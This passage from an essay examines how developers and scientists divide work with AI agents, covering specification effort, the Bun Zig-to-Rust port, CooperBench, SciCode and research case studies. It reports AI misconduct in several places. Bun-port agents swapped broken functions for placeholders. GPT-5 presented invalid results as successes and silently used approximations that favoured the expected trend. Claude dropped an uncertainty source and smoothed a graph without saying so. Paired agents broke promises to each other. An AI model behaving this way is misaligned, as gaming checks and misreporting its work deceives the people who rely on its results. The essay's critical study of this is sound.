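In the study, developers who knew a project and guided an agent step by step did better than those who handed the agent the issue description, but their knowledge of the project may have mattered as much as the steps.

### From a vague request to a specification

Much of the incremental group's extra work went into specification, the *s* in the labour account. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed a developer doing this kind of work in a prompt to add a feature to a text annotation program. An issue for the feature might read only "let users score annotations", but in the prompt the developer settled the questions that such an issue would leave open.

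| Open question | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| What scores can a user give? | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| How does the user give one? | Hover over the annotation and press the number key |
| Where does the score appear? | In a small bubble at the bottom left of the highlighted text |
| Which parts of the screen change? | The main panels only; the separate annotations panel can wait |
| What happens when the user saves? | The program stores the scores with the other annotation data |
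| Where does the new code go? | First an optional field in two data types, then the key presses in a named function, then the drawing code |

The prompt ended by asking for only the first of its three steps. It is a little over 200 words long, so typing it at 40 words a minute takes about five minutes, or nearly two minutes per step. This doesn't include time spent deciding what the feature should do or checking the result.

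An agent could probably have found the right function for the key presses by searching the code, but it couldn't have found out that the annotations panel could wait, because that was the developer's decision. An agent's ability to search the code therefore saves developers more time on supplying context than on deciding what to build. Even this careful prompt doesn't specify whether pressing a key again should remove the score.

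Some omissions are much harder to notice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft. One gave the example of asking an agent for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code that stops at T, but the developer also wanted a new setting for the length of the break and hadn't asked for one. The code would run without an error, and the omission would show only when somebody needed a longer stop.

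Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they couldn't always predict how much detail an agent would need. One found himself telling it to use Python even though that seemed obvious. Another compared writing a prompt to building a story, because he had the pieces in his head but had to put them in a coherent order.

### What the developer knows but hasn't written down

Tacit knowledge makes this harder, because the person who has it may not realise that the model lacks it. In *Sharp Tools*, one developer told the agent that the project didn't usually set an upper limit on a version number. The explanation took one sentence, but something first had to remind the developer that the agent lacked this information.

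Developers included expert knowledge in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of prompts that asked the agent to revise its code. Among the 12 developers with managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. Seeing a wrong answer apparently reminded developers of what they had left out, and someone who writes all her requests in advance doesn't get that reminder.

Other knowledge is difficult to put into a request at all. When the agent started a long set of tests, one developer knew from experience with the project that they were failing. He didn't tell the agent and worked on the issue by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. In another session, the agent had only the code to go on, and its explanation contradicted a maintainer's comments on the issue. The developer knew whose opinion mattered in the project.

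The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this problem in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that a programmer's main product is a theory of the program, meaning an understanding of how the program relates to the activity it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how it could change to meet a new demand. The code and documentation express only part of this theory.

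Naur's example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group that wanted to extend it had the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first. Yet several of the second group's proposed extensions ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure and added patches that would have undermined its simplicity. Members of the first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over the compiler without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it ineffective.

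If Naur was right, a complete specification is impossible for some changes. A developer can write down the rule about version numbers, but she can't list in advance every judgement she would make on seeing a bad proposal. She can make those judgements one at a time as she reads the model's answers, which suits the incremental strategy. Naur's view also implies that a programmer can't hand a whole project to a newcomer with only notes to explain it, and a model starting a fresh call is in the newcomer's position.

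His argument doesn't settle how much a model can reconstruct. A current model can read a large body of code faster than Naur's second group could, and it may recognise a common design from other projects. But the code may not show the reason for leaving the web shop's regional setting alone, which was that the payroll report depended on it.

### Removing the details on purpose

The developers in *Sharp Tools* decided how much to tell the agent, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of missing information. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied how much information agents received in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They had a model rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified as summaries that left out details. Agents worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who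 had the full issue.

Asking questions raised agents' success by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. But the models had trouble distinguishing complete issues from incomplete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask when they needed to. Agents attempted the same tasks with and without the details, so the results are stronger evidence than the *Sharp Tools* comparison that missing information causes failures and that supplying it later fixes some of them.

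The simulated user had an advantage over a real one because a complete answer already existed in writing. A developer who hasn't decided what a second press of the key should do has to work that out before she can reply.

With one more request, a developer can also have a non-agentic model list anything unclear before it writes code. This gives her some of the benefit of the experiment's third condition, but she still depends on the model to identify what is missing and on her own knowledge to answer its questions.

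### How developers divide work now

In late 2025, experienced developers still gave agents small pieces of work at a time. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers from August to October and surveyed 99 more. Two of the 13 had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither ever ran more than six steps at a time. The group's median was 1.8 steps per prompt. At those two developers' pace, either plan would take 30 to 40 prompts.

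The survey answers suggest why. Respondents mentioned following well-defined plans as suitable for agents 28 times and as unsuitable twice. Most mentions were unfavorable for high-level planning (13 suitable, 23 unsuitable), work that needed knowledge of the business (two to 15), and vague or open-ended tasks (none to seven). However, one respondent said newer models could handle larger tasks, whereas a few months earlier tasks had to be "pretty small" to get good output.

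The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues split tasks partly to make checking easier. A small piece affects fewer files, and the developer can test it separately. A small piece also leaves the agent fewer decisions. One developer learned this from a project where he gave the agent too much freedom. The agent made an important technical choice in one part, forgot it hours later, and made a different choice elsewhere.

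By 2026, many developers thought the agent should split up the work. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first studied the writings of four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early. In 2025, all four still decided for themselves how to break up the work. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 activities.

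| Activity | Mainly the human | Both equally | Mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Writing and improving task descriptions | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
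| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

These developers would keep control of the goal and the standard for success but leave much of the task splitting to the AI. This is nearly the reverse of having a person plan every subtask while the model only answers. Among 69 people who didn't regularly use coding agents, 55% of those who answered thought a person should do most of the splitting.

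The change since 2025 is less certain than it looks in the table. Four prominent programmers are a poor baseline for 171 survey respondents, and the respondents said who *should* do the work, which may differ from who does it. They were recruited through professional contacts and LinkedIn, and nearly two thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany answered similarly to those elsewhere, but the volunteers as a whole may still have been unusually enthusiastic.

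Developers also varied their approach with the task. Among the agent users, 34% preferred to work closely with the agent throughout when a change was familiar and easy to check, compared with 78% when it involved an unfamiliar part of the system or subtle requirements. A project that relies on a lot of tacit knowledge is therefore likely to take up much of a person's time, even if the agent proposes how to divide the work.

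### When explaining takes longer than doing

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about when they chose to work without one. Fifty-nine percent worked alone when that would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half also kept some work for themselves to understand a problem or practise a skill.

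The labour account gives a simple test for this choice. If a person needs *w* minutes to do a subtask herself, and each attempt by the model succeeds with probability *p*, the model saves her time when

(s + c + k)/p < w

where *s*, *c* and *k* are again the times to specify the subtask, supply its context and check the answer. This assumes that a failed attempt costs her as much as a successful one.

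Suppose a change takes a developer 15 minutes by hand. Each time she gives it to an AI, she spends four minutes explaining it and finding the context, then five minutes checking the result. If four in five attempts succeed and she retries after each failure, she spends 11.25 minutes on average and saves nearly four. If only half succeed, she spends 18 minutes on average, three more than she would by hand.

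Retries can take nearly as much work as first attempts. Two developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they reviewed all the code again after every correction because the agent might have changed something else. Another found that an agent seldom recovered when he redirected it halfway, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started over.

Written project rules can reduce the time developers spend explaining. One interviewee kept a file of basic project instructions for the agent and considered it his most important asset. If such a file takes two hours to write and saves one minute per request, it makes up for the writing time after 120 requests. Over the 192 calls of the 16-hour task, it would save a little over an hour after subtracting the writing time. But the developer has to keep the file accurate, and it can hold only what they have thought to write down.

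### Whether better models save labour or move it to review

In the 15-minute example, a perfectly reliable model would only cut the developer's time from 11.25 minutes to nine, because she would still have to explain the task and check the answer. A better model saves much more time if it can find the context itself, or if the same explanation covers a larger job. Developers seem to be using agents in both ways. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the agent users thought the agent should do at least half of the splitting, and just over half thought the same about judging which information matters.

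Larger jobs also produce more code to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written, followed by keeping track of changes across files and sessions. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produced.

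Part of the saving may therefore come from skipped checks. Half the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking at it closely. With separate calls, there are no agent actions to approve, but the developer has to run every command herself.

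Developers still often stepped in because specifications were unclear. Sixty-five percent of respondents had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and 34% to stop a risky or destructive command. One respondent complained of spending more time explaining the code and correcting the agent's assumptions.

The two 2026 surveys recorded opinions and habits, and neither measured how long the work took. Their results are consistent with a real reduction in total labour, with review making up a larger share of the remaining work. They can't show how large the reduction is, or whether it would persist if developers checked everything they now accept without checking. Wu and colleagues also surveyed only current users, so their sample leaves out people who tried agents and stopped using them because supervision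 took too much effort.

Review can also affect later specifications. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had only a superficial understanding of code an agent had written for him, and that even changing a font size took him a long time. In Naur's terms, he lacked a theory of the program. A developer who splits her work and reads each piece spends more time at first, but she is better prepared to specify the next piece.

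## Porting a large codebase and splitting features between agents

The developers in these studies mostly worked on one issue at a time. A team can also split a larger project among many workers at once. Two cases from 2026 show how much the result depends on the project. In one, up to 64 agents working in parallel translated more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. In the other, two agents each adding a small feature to the same program succeeded just over half as often as one agent adding both.

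### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Its co-founder, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude Code to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in May 2026. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

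Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then went through the whole codebase and listed how long each stored value had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning. Sumner ran about 50 such loops over the 11 days. He calls them workflows, and the order of the jobs was fixed, but an agent did each job.

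Sumner spent most of his time reading the output for recurring problems and having Claude change the loops, rather than correcting code himself. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the project ran commands that hid or erased one another's unsaved work. He banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, while trying to make the code compile, agents replaced some faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

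### What the old program had already settled

The old code was a complete specification of what Bun should do. Sumner also kept its structure, so each new file had an old one to match. In its guide to code migrations, Anthropic (2026) says they suit large numbers of agents partly because the existing code serves as a specification, the work divides into thousands of files, and tests can check the result without a person.

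Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, the tests made 1.39 million checks. The Rust version passed all the tests on all six platforms before Sumner adopted it, and he reports that he skipped or deleted none.

A team can manage with fewer tests if it still has the old program. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He had no suitable tests, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, improving the rules after each run and keeping only the third result.

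Bun's tests missed some faults, and Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line ran an operation and checked its result. Zig always ran the operation, but Rust removed the whole line from the version released to users, so live page updates failed in some projects.

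Liu (2026) objected soon after the port that tests cover only known behaviour and that no person had read the whole codebase. Sumner later wrote that he compared a lot of the old and new code by hand, but this still left much of it unread by any person. The new Bun works in practice. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program, which indicates that Claude Code's many users now run it. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year of work for three engineers is only his estimate.

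### The same port by separate calls

The translation itself hardly needed agents. Sumner told the translating agents not to run the compiler or any slow command, so their job was mainly to turn one file and the guide into another file. A program could have sent each file to a non-agentic model in a separate call, much as Agentless does when it repairs a bug. This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

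The next stage was harder to divide. Sumner wanted about 100 packages that the compiler could process separately, so they couldn't depend on one another in a circle. Much of the old code had circular dependencies, and no agent working on a single file could decide where that code should go. He used one loop to make these decisions for the whole project and another to move the code. That exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A program sorted them by file, and agents then fixed them. Separate calls could probably have fixed many of them, since an error message usually names the file and line.

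Agents were most useful once the code compiled but didn't work. Bun crashed on startup, and then individual commands and tests failed. A crash report shows where a program stopped, but the fault may be in a file the report doesn't mention, so somebody has to search the code, try a fix and rerun the program. Agents reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. With separate calls, a person would have had to do much of the searching for each failure.

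Sumner's figures give three rough estimates of how many calls the port would have required. The first assumes that each of the 6,502 changes the agents saved needed four calls, one for each job in the loop. This estimate is probably too low, because some early changes contained dozens of files. The second assumes that the three engineers would have worked 2,000 hours each and divides their time into five-minute units. The third divides the 690 million tokens the agents wrote into responses of 4,000 tokens.

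| Basis of the estimate | Calls | Human time at 20 seconds a call | Human time at 2 minutes a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved changes | 26,000 | 144 hours | 867 hours |
| Five-minute units of human work | 72,000 | 400 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Tokens written | 172,500 | 958 hours | 5,750 hours |

Twenty seconds is enough to copy a request and its answer but not to read them. Two minutes is the lower figure from the labour account and includes a brief check. On the middle estimate, the person would spend 2,400 hours, or 1.2 working years, less than half the time the three engineers would need. But if Sumner worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, he spent only 132 hours. At $60 an hour, the 2,400 hours would cost $144,000, nearly as much as the $165,000 that Sumner's tokens cost at Anthropic's list prices.

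Using a program to send the requests would remove most of this labour from the translation stage while keeping the model non-agentic. It would remove much less from the search for faults, where each request depends on what the last attempt showed. Using a program would also remove the two-minute checks. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read.

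### Two agents with related features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much less favourable division of work. It used 652 tasks across 12 open-source libraries, and each task required two new features. The features were small, averaging 52 changed lines each, and compatible, but their code usually overlapped.

In one condition, a single agent added both features. In the other, two agents each worked on one feature in a separate copy of the project. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. A program then merged their changes, and a small model resolved trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. A task counted as a success only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

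| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs of agents completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Khatua and colleagues report a loss of 30% to about 50%, depending on how they calculate it. They also tested larger groups on 46 tasks, and the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that drop may be because more features had to work together.

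Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. Their messages made their edits less likely to conflict, but didn't significantly improve any model's success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on 28% of tasks with or without messages.

In one case, two agents each had to add an option to Jinja, a library for filling in page templates. Both options affected how Jinja groups a list, such as users by city. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same place, and the second agent's option reversed the order of the groups. Both belonged in the first lines of the same function. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent wrote that capitalization would matter by default, when the correct default was to ignore it, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

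Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures. In 42%, an agent had heard about its partner's work but proceeded as if it would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. The remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

Khatua and colleagues told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to specify exact files and line numbers, but not to agree on how the features should behave, which may have encouraged them to neglect defaults. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The researchers chose features that were likely to conflict, so their results show what happens when work is split at a bad boundary, not how often real projects have one.

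### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used up to nine models on each benchmark and gave a team about the same total budget as a single agent. In the team most like a person directing a model, a coordinating agent split the task, gave the parts to other agents and combined their results.

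| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

For a question about a merger, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study the effects on its operations, because none of them needed the others' results to start. An agent crafting a diorite wall, by contrast, looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and then crafts the wall. Teams split the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent had any real work to do.

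Part of the loss came from the fixed budget, since every message left less of it for the task. A person who makes the calls has no such limit on the model's side, but the messages take up her time. The results for repairing software and for command-line tasks are less certain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

Checking made a difference too. When agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them, they succeeded on 37% of tasks on average, compared with 47% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of a benchmark. Their formula explained only 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, so the threshold is rough. If it holds, teams will have an advantage on fewer tasks as models improve.

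### Why some boundaries work

The economist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each component but only weakly between components. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. An engineer can therefore study each room separately over an hour, but over a day she has to consider the neighbouring rooms too, though only their average temperatures.

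*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) describes a way to create such boundaries. Programmers should list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a single module, a part of the program that someone can write separately. The other modules use it through an *interface*, a short description of the operations it provides, and don't depend on how it works inside. Parnas warned against starting with a flowchart of the processing steps, because several steps often depend on the same decision.

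The web shop's date fault was hard to split because the export and import scripts both depended on the order of day and month. If both had used one small module to write and read dates, a single call could have corrected that module without changing either script. The analyst's eight requests had the problem Parnas described, because she divided the work by the order of its steps and almost every step relied on the same assumption about how to read a date.

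In Jinja, the split between the two agents' work fell within the first lines of one function, so each agent's choices affected the other's code. Bun's files also shared many decisions, but Sumner had settled most of them in the porting guide before the agents began. Dividing a project therefore works when the agents have few decisions to coordinate while they work, either because each decision affects only one part or because someone has made the shared decisions in advance.

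### The person as the only channel

A person who uses separate calls can avoid the paired agents' main mistake. She can request the first Jinja option, check its default, and paste the finished function into the request for the second. She knows about both features, so she is more like the single agent than either member of the pair. Khatua and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it loses any time that two agents might save by working in parallel.

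However, every message between calls has to go through her or a program she controls. If *q* decisions come up during the work, each affects *f* other pieces, and passing one on takes *m* minutes, she spends

q·f·m

minutes on messages. Take the 16-hour task as 32 half-hour calls that each need five minutes of her time, or 2.7 hours in all. Three decisions that each affect two other pieces add 12 minutes at two minutes a message. Twenty decisions that each affect ten pieces add 6.7 hours, far more than the calls themselves.

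If a program adds her running list of decisions to every request, she writes down each of the twenty decisions only once, which takes 40 minutes in total. But the list doesn't correct finished pieces, and in the Jinja case she would still have to notice that the second answer had changed the default.

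## Scientific research split into subproblems

Sumner could make the shared decisions for Bun's port before the agents began because the old program already worked. In research, some of those decisions depend on results nobody has yet. Scientists still divide much of their work, especially programming, and there is now good evidence on how well models do the individual tasks.

### Eighty problems that scientists divided

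*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built mainly from scripts that scientists use in their everyday work, in fields from optics to ecology. The scientists divided 80 main problems into 338 subproblems. Each subproblem describes the inputs and output of one Python function that the model has to write. Half the main problems have three subproblems or fewer, and the longest has 15.

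A model solves a subproblem if its function passes the tests. It solves the main problem only if it solves every subproblem and the combined program also works. As in the Towers of Hanoi, the chance of getting everything right falls with each added step. If errors are independent, a model that gets 26% of functions right would solve fewer than 2% of three-part problems. A model that gets 98% right would solve 94% of three-part problems, but only 74% of problems with 15 parts.

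In the standard test, the model builds on its own earlier functions, even when they are wrong. The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only three of the 65 main problems in the test set, or 4.6%. When Tian and colleagues supplied correct versions of the earlier functions, models generally did better with more of these functions, up to about nine. This comparison is rough, because a problem's eighth step may be easier or harder than its second.

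### What the benchmark left out

Those scores are now out of date. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led a public ranking of SciCode results by solving 60% of subproblems, but newer models had almost stopped improving. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced this slowdown to defects in the benchmark. They found 263 defects in the 65 test problems, 192 of which made the tests reject correct answers. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the other defects, and ran 12 recent models on the original and corrected versions.

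| | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems solved | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Main problems solved | 9–27% | 69–92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best scores on the corrected version. It failed five of 287 subproblems, each in a different main problem, so it failed five of the 64 main problems. GPT-5.5 failed 14 subproblems, but they were concentrated in six main problems. In this version of the test, later steps can use correct copies of earlier functions, so one mistake doesn't cause others. The scores are therefore closer to what a person would get by correcting each answer before the next call than to what a program would get by passing on every answer unchecked.

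The defects also show how hard it is to specify a subproblem. The most common type, with 77 cases, was an unstated convention. One problem required factoring a matrix by a standard method. Two versions of the method are equally valid and differ only in the sign of one column and one number, but the tests accepted only one version. The defects remained even though at least two scientists from the field and one from outside it had checked every problem. Hu and colleagues judged that 150 of the 192 harmful defects took specialist knowledge to notice, so asking a colleague to proofread a request may not be enough.

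SciCode also includes background text in which scientists explain the theory behind each step. Models had this text for the results above, and they did much worse on the corrected benchmark without it.

| Model | Subproblems, with background | Subproblems, without | Main problems, with background | Main problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 83% | 91% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 81% | 88% | 52% |
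| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% | 78% | 58% |

Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems on which at least two of these models succeeded only with the background. In one, about tiny particles held in place by light, the three models derived three incompatible formulas for the system's energy. In another, the prompt gave the correct equation, which had an unusual form, and all three models replaced it with the textbook form. Supplying the right context therefore didn't guarantee that a model would use it.

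SciCode can't show whether splitting a problem helps, because none of its settings gives a model the main problem without the subproblems. The scientists also divided most of the problems after writing working code for them, whereas a researcher with a new question has to choose the subproblems before knowing which will be useful.

### Six hours on a fusion problem

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from researchers who directed a model through conversation. Several contributors work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, and they chose which cases to include. One of the most detailed accounts is by Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

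Spears studies a type of fusion in which a small fuel capsule implodes and its hot centre ignites the colder, denser fuel around it. He wanted to find the density profile between the two regions that would let the burn spread most easily. In his first prompt, he described three regions of fuel and the physical effects to include, and asked for code, an optimisation and plots. He also said that he expected some intermediate profile to work best.

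GPT-5 proposed the equations, the physical data and a method for solving them, and wrote the code in minutes. Spears estimated that the code alone would have taken him a few working days. But he had to suggest how to describe the density profile, and then spent several hours adjusting the simulation. He couldn't tell which profile was better when the centre was so hot that everything exploded or so cool that nothing burned. He replanned between answers, much as the web shop's analyst did when she saw the negative payment delays.

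Several of the answers were wrong. GPT-5 presented empty, noisy or invalid results as successes. It also replaced detailed calculations with approximations without telling Spears, and these produced the trends he appeared to want. He caught such errors because he knew roughly what a real result should look like. The model was usually good at fixing a problem once he pointed it out.

As a further check, Spears had GPT-5 help derive a theoretical rule for the best profile, and the rule's predictions were fairly close to the simulation's results. But this match can't confirm one part of the theory, in which particles released by fusion travel ahead of the burn and warm the next layer of fuel. The code that Spears published as the source of his results puts all the particles' energy back where they formed. It includes a function for how far they travel but never calls it. This mismatch between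 theory and code is the kind of silent substitution that Spears warned about.

He spent about six hours on the project and estimated that it would otherwise have taken six person-months. He called this a thousandfold saving, but at 160 working hours a month it is about 160-fold. The six-month figure is also his own estimate of work that nobody did, and the result was quick and exploratory. GPT-5 appears to have run simulations itself and could see the earlier conversation, so this wasn't a strict series of separate calls.

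### A right answer to the wrong subproblem

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the collection, made smaller requests. He found that GPT-5 could solve well-defined subproblems in seconds and explain why some of his more precise ideas would fail. When his questions were open-ended or his ideas were only sketched, it tended to agree with him and write arguments that proved flawed on close reading.

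One of his subproblems came from a larger proof, in which he wanted to show that a sequence of functions converges to a limit. He thought it would be enough if the functions all belonged to a compact set. He described a candidate set, and GPT-5 proved in 22 seconds that it was compact. He estimated that this saved him one to three hours.

The proof was correct, but a research student noticed that Gowers had defined the set too narrowly for it to be useful. Gowers asked about a wider set, and GPT-5 wrongly answered that it wasn't compact, giving a counterexample that he accepted until he began writing an account of the episode and had doubts. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, then gave an argument that a suitable wider set was compact. His collaborators then pointed out that he hadn't shown that the functions would stay inside the set, so even this result might not be enough for his proof.

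Better answers from the model would have prevented only one of these setbacks. The others came from Gowers's choice of subproblem, and his human collaborators noticed them. They knew what the larger proof required, while the model had been given only the question about the set.

### A physics paper in two weeks

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, describes a longer project that gives a better idea of the labour involved. Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, directed Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts and never edited a file himself. After two weeks and more than 110 drafts, he had a paper that he considered rigorous and important.

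According to AI Productivity, Schwartz divided the project into 102 tasks in seven stages and spent 50 to 60 hours supervising it. That is about half an hour per task, far more than the two to five minutes per call assumed in the labour account, though each task was probably much larger than one of those calls. The project's record contains 51,248 messages. If Schwartz had written or read them all, he would have had about four seconds for each, so most must have come from Claude's own work with files and programs. Claude was therefore working as an agent between his instructions.

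Some of Claude's errors would have been easy to miss. Schwartz asked for a graph with a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude left out one source on the grounds that it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve. The graph looked excellent, but when Schwartz discovered the changes, he concluded that he would have to check every step.

In a passage quoted by Duraisamy (2026), Schwartz estimated that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. Three to five months of full-time work is 480 to 800 hours, so with AI he may have needed a sixteenth to an eighth of that time. But the estimate is again a researcher's guess about his own work, on a problem he knew how to solve. He wrote that he needed his expertise to judge whether Claude's results were accurate. A less experienced physicist might have spent fewer hours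 supervising and published the false graph.

### Two papers that agents wrote alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left the research choices to agents. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was given earlier. Each paper's researchers helped write the question without hinting at a promising approach, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

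The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The human authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' first approaches, but abandoned them after small or poorly designed tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

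More computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A lack of criticism wasn't the main problem either, since their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But the reviewer listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

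Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times during the runs: they fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave the agents 24 more hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. None of this changed the direction of the research. A useful comparison, which nobody has run, would let each author redirect the agent for half an hour a day, or three hours in all. If the resulting papers were much better, a small amount of human judgement would have been enough to make the agents' engineering useful.

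The result is preliminary because it covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own solutions and might have preferred them. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar failures, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

### What OpenAI counts as an intervention

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

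OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved "1 or more interventions". Its text doesn't define an intervention, which could mean answering a question, adding a preference or replacing a failed method. These require very different amounts of skill and time. It is also unclear whether the agent would have failed without help. An AI classifier judged success, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

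Even so, fewer than half of the agents' successes on these tasks came without an intervention, so their overall success rate overstates what they did alone. How well they would have done alone is hard to work out, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. A fair comparison with a person using separate calls would also need to include the hours OpenAI's researchers spent on interventions, which the company doesn't report.

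### Which parts of research divide well

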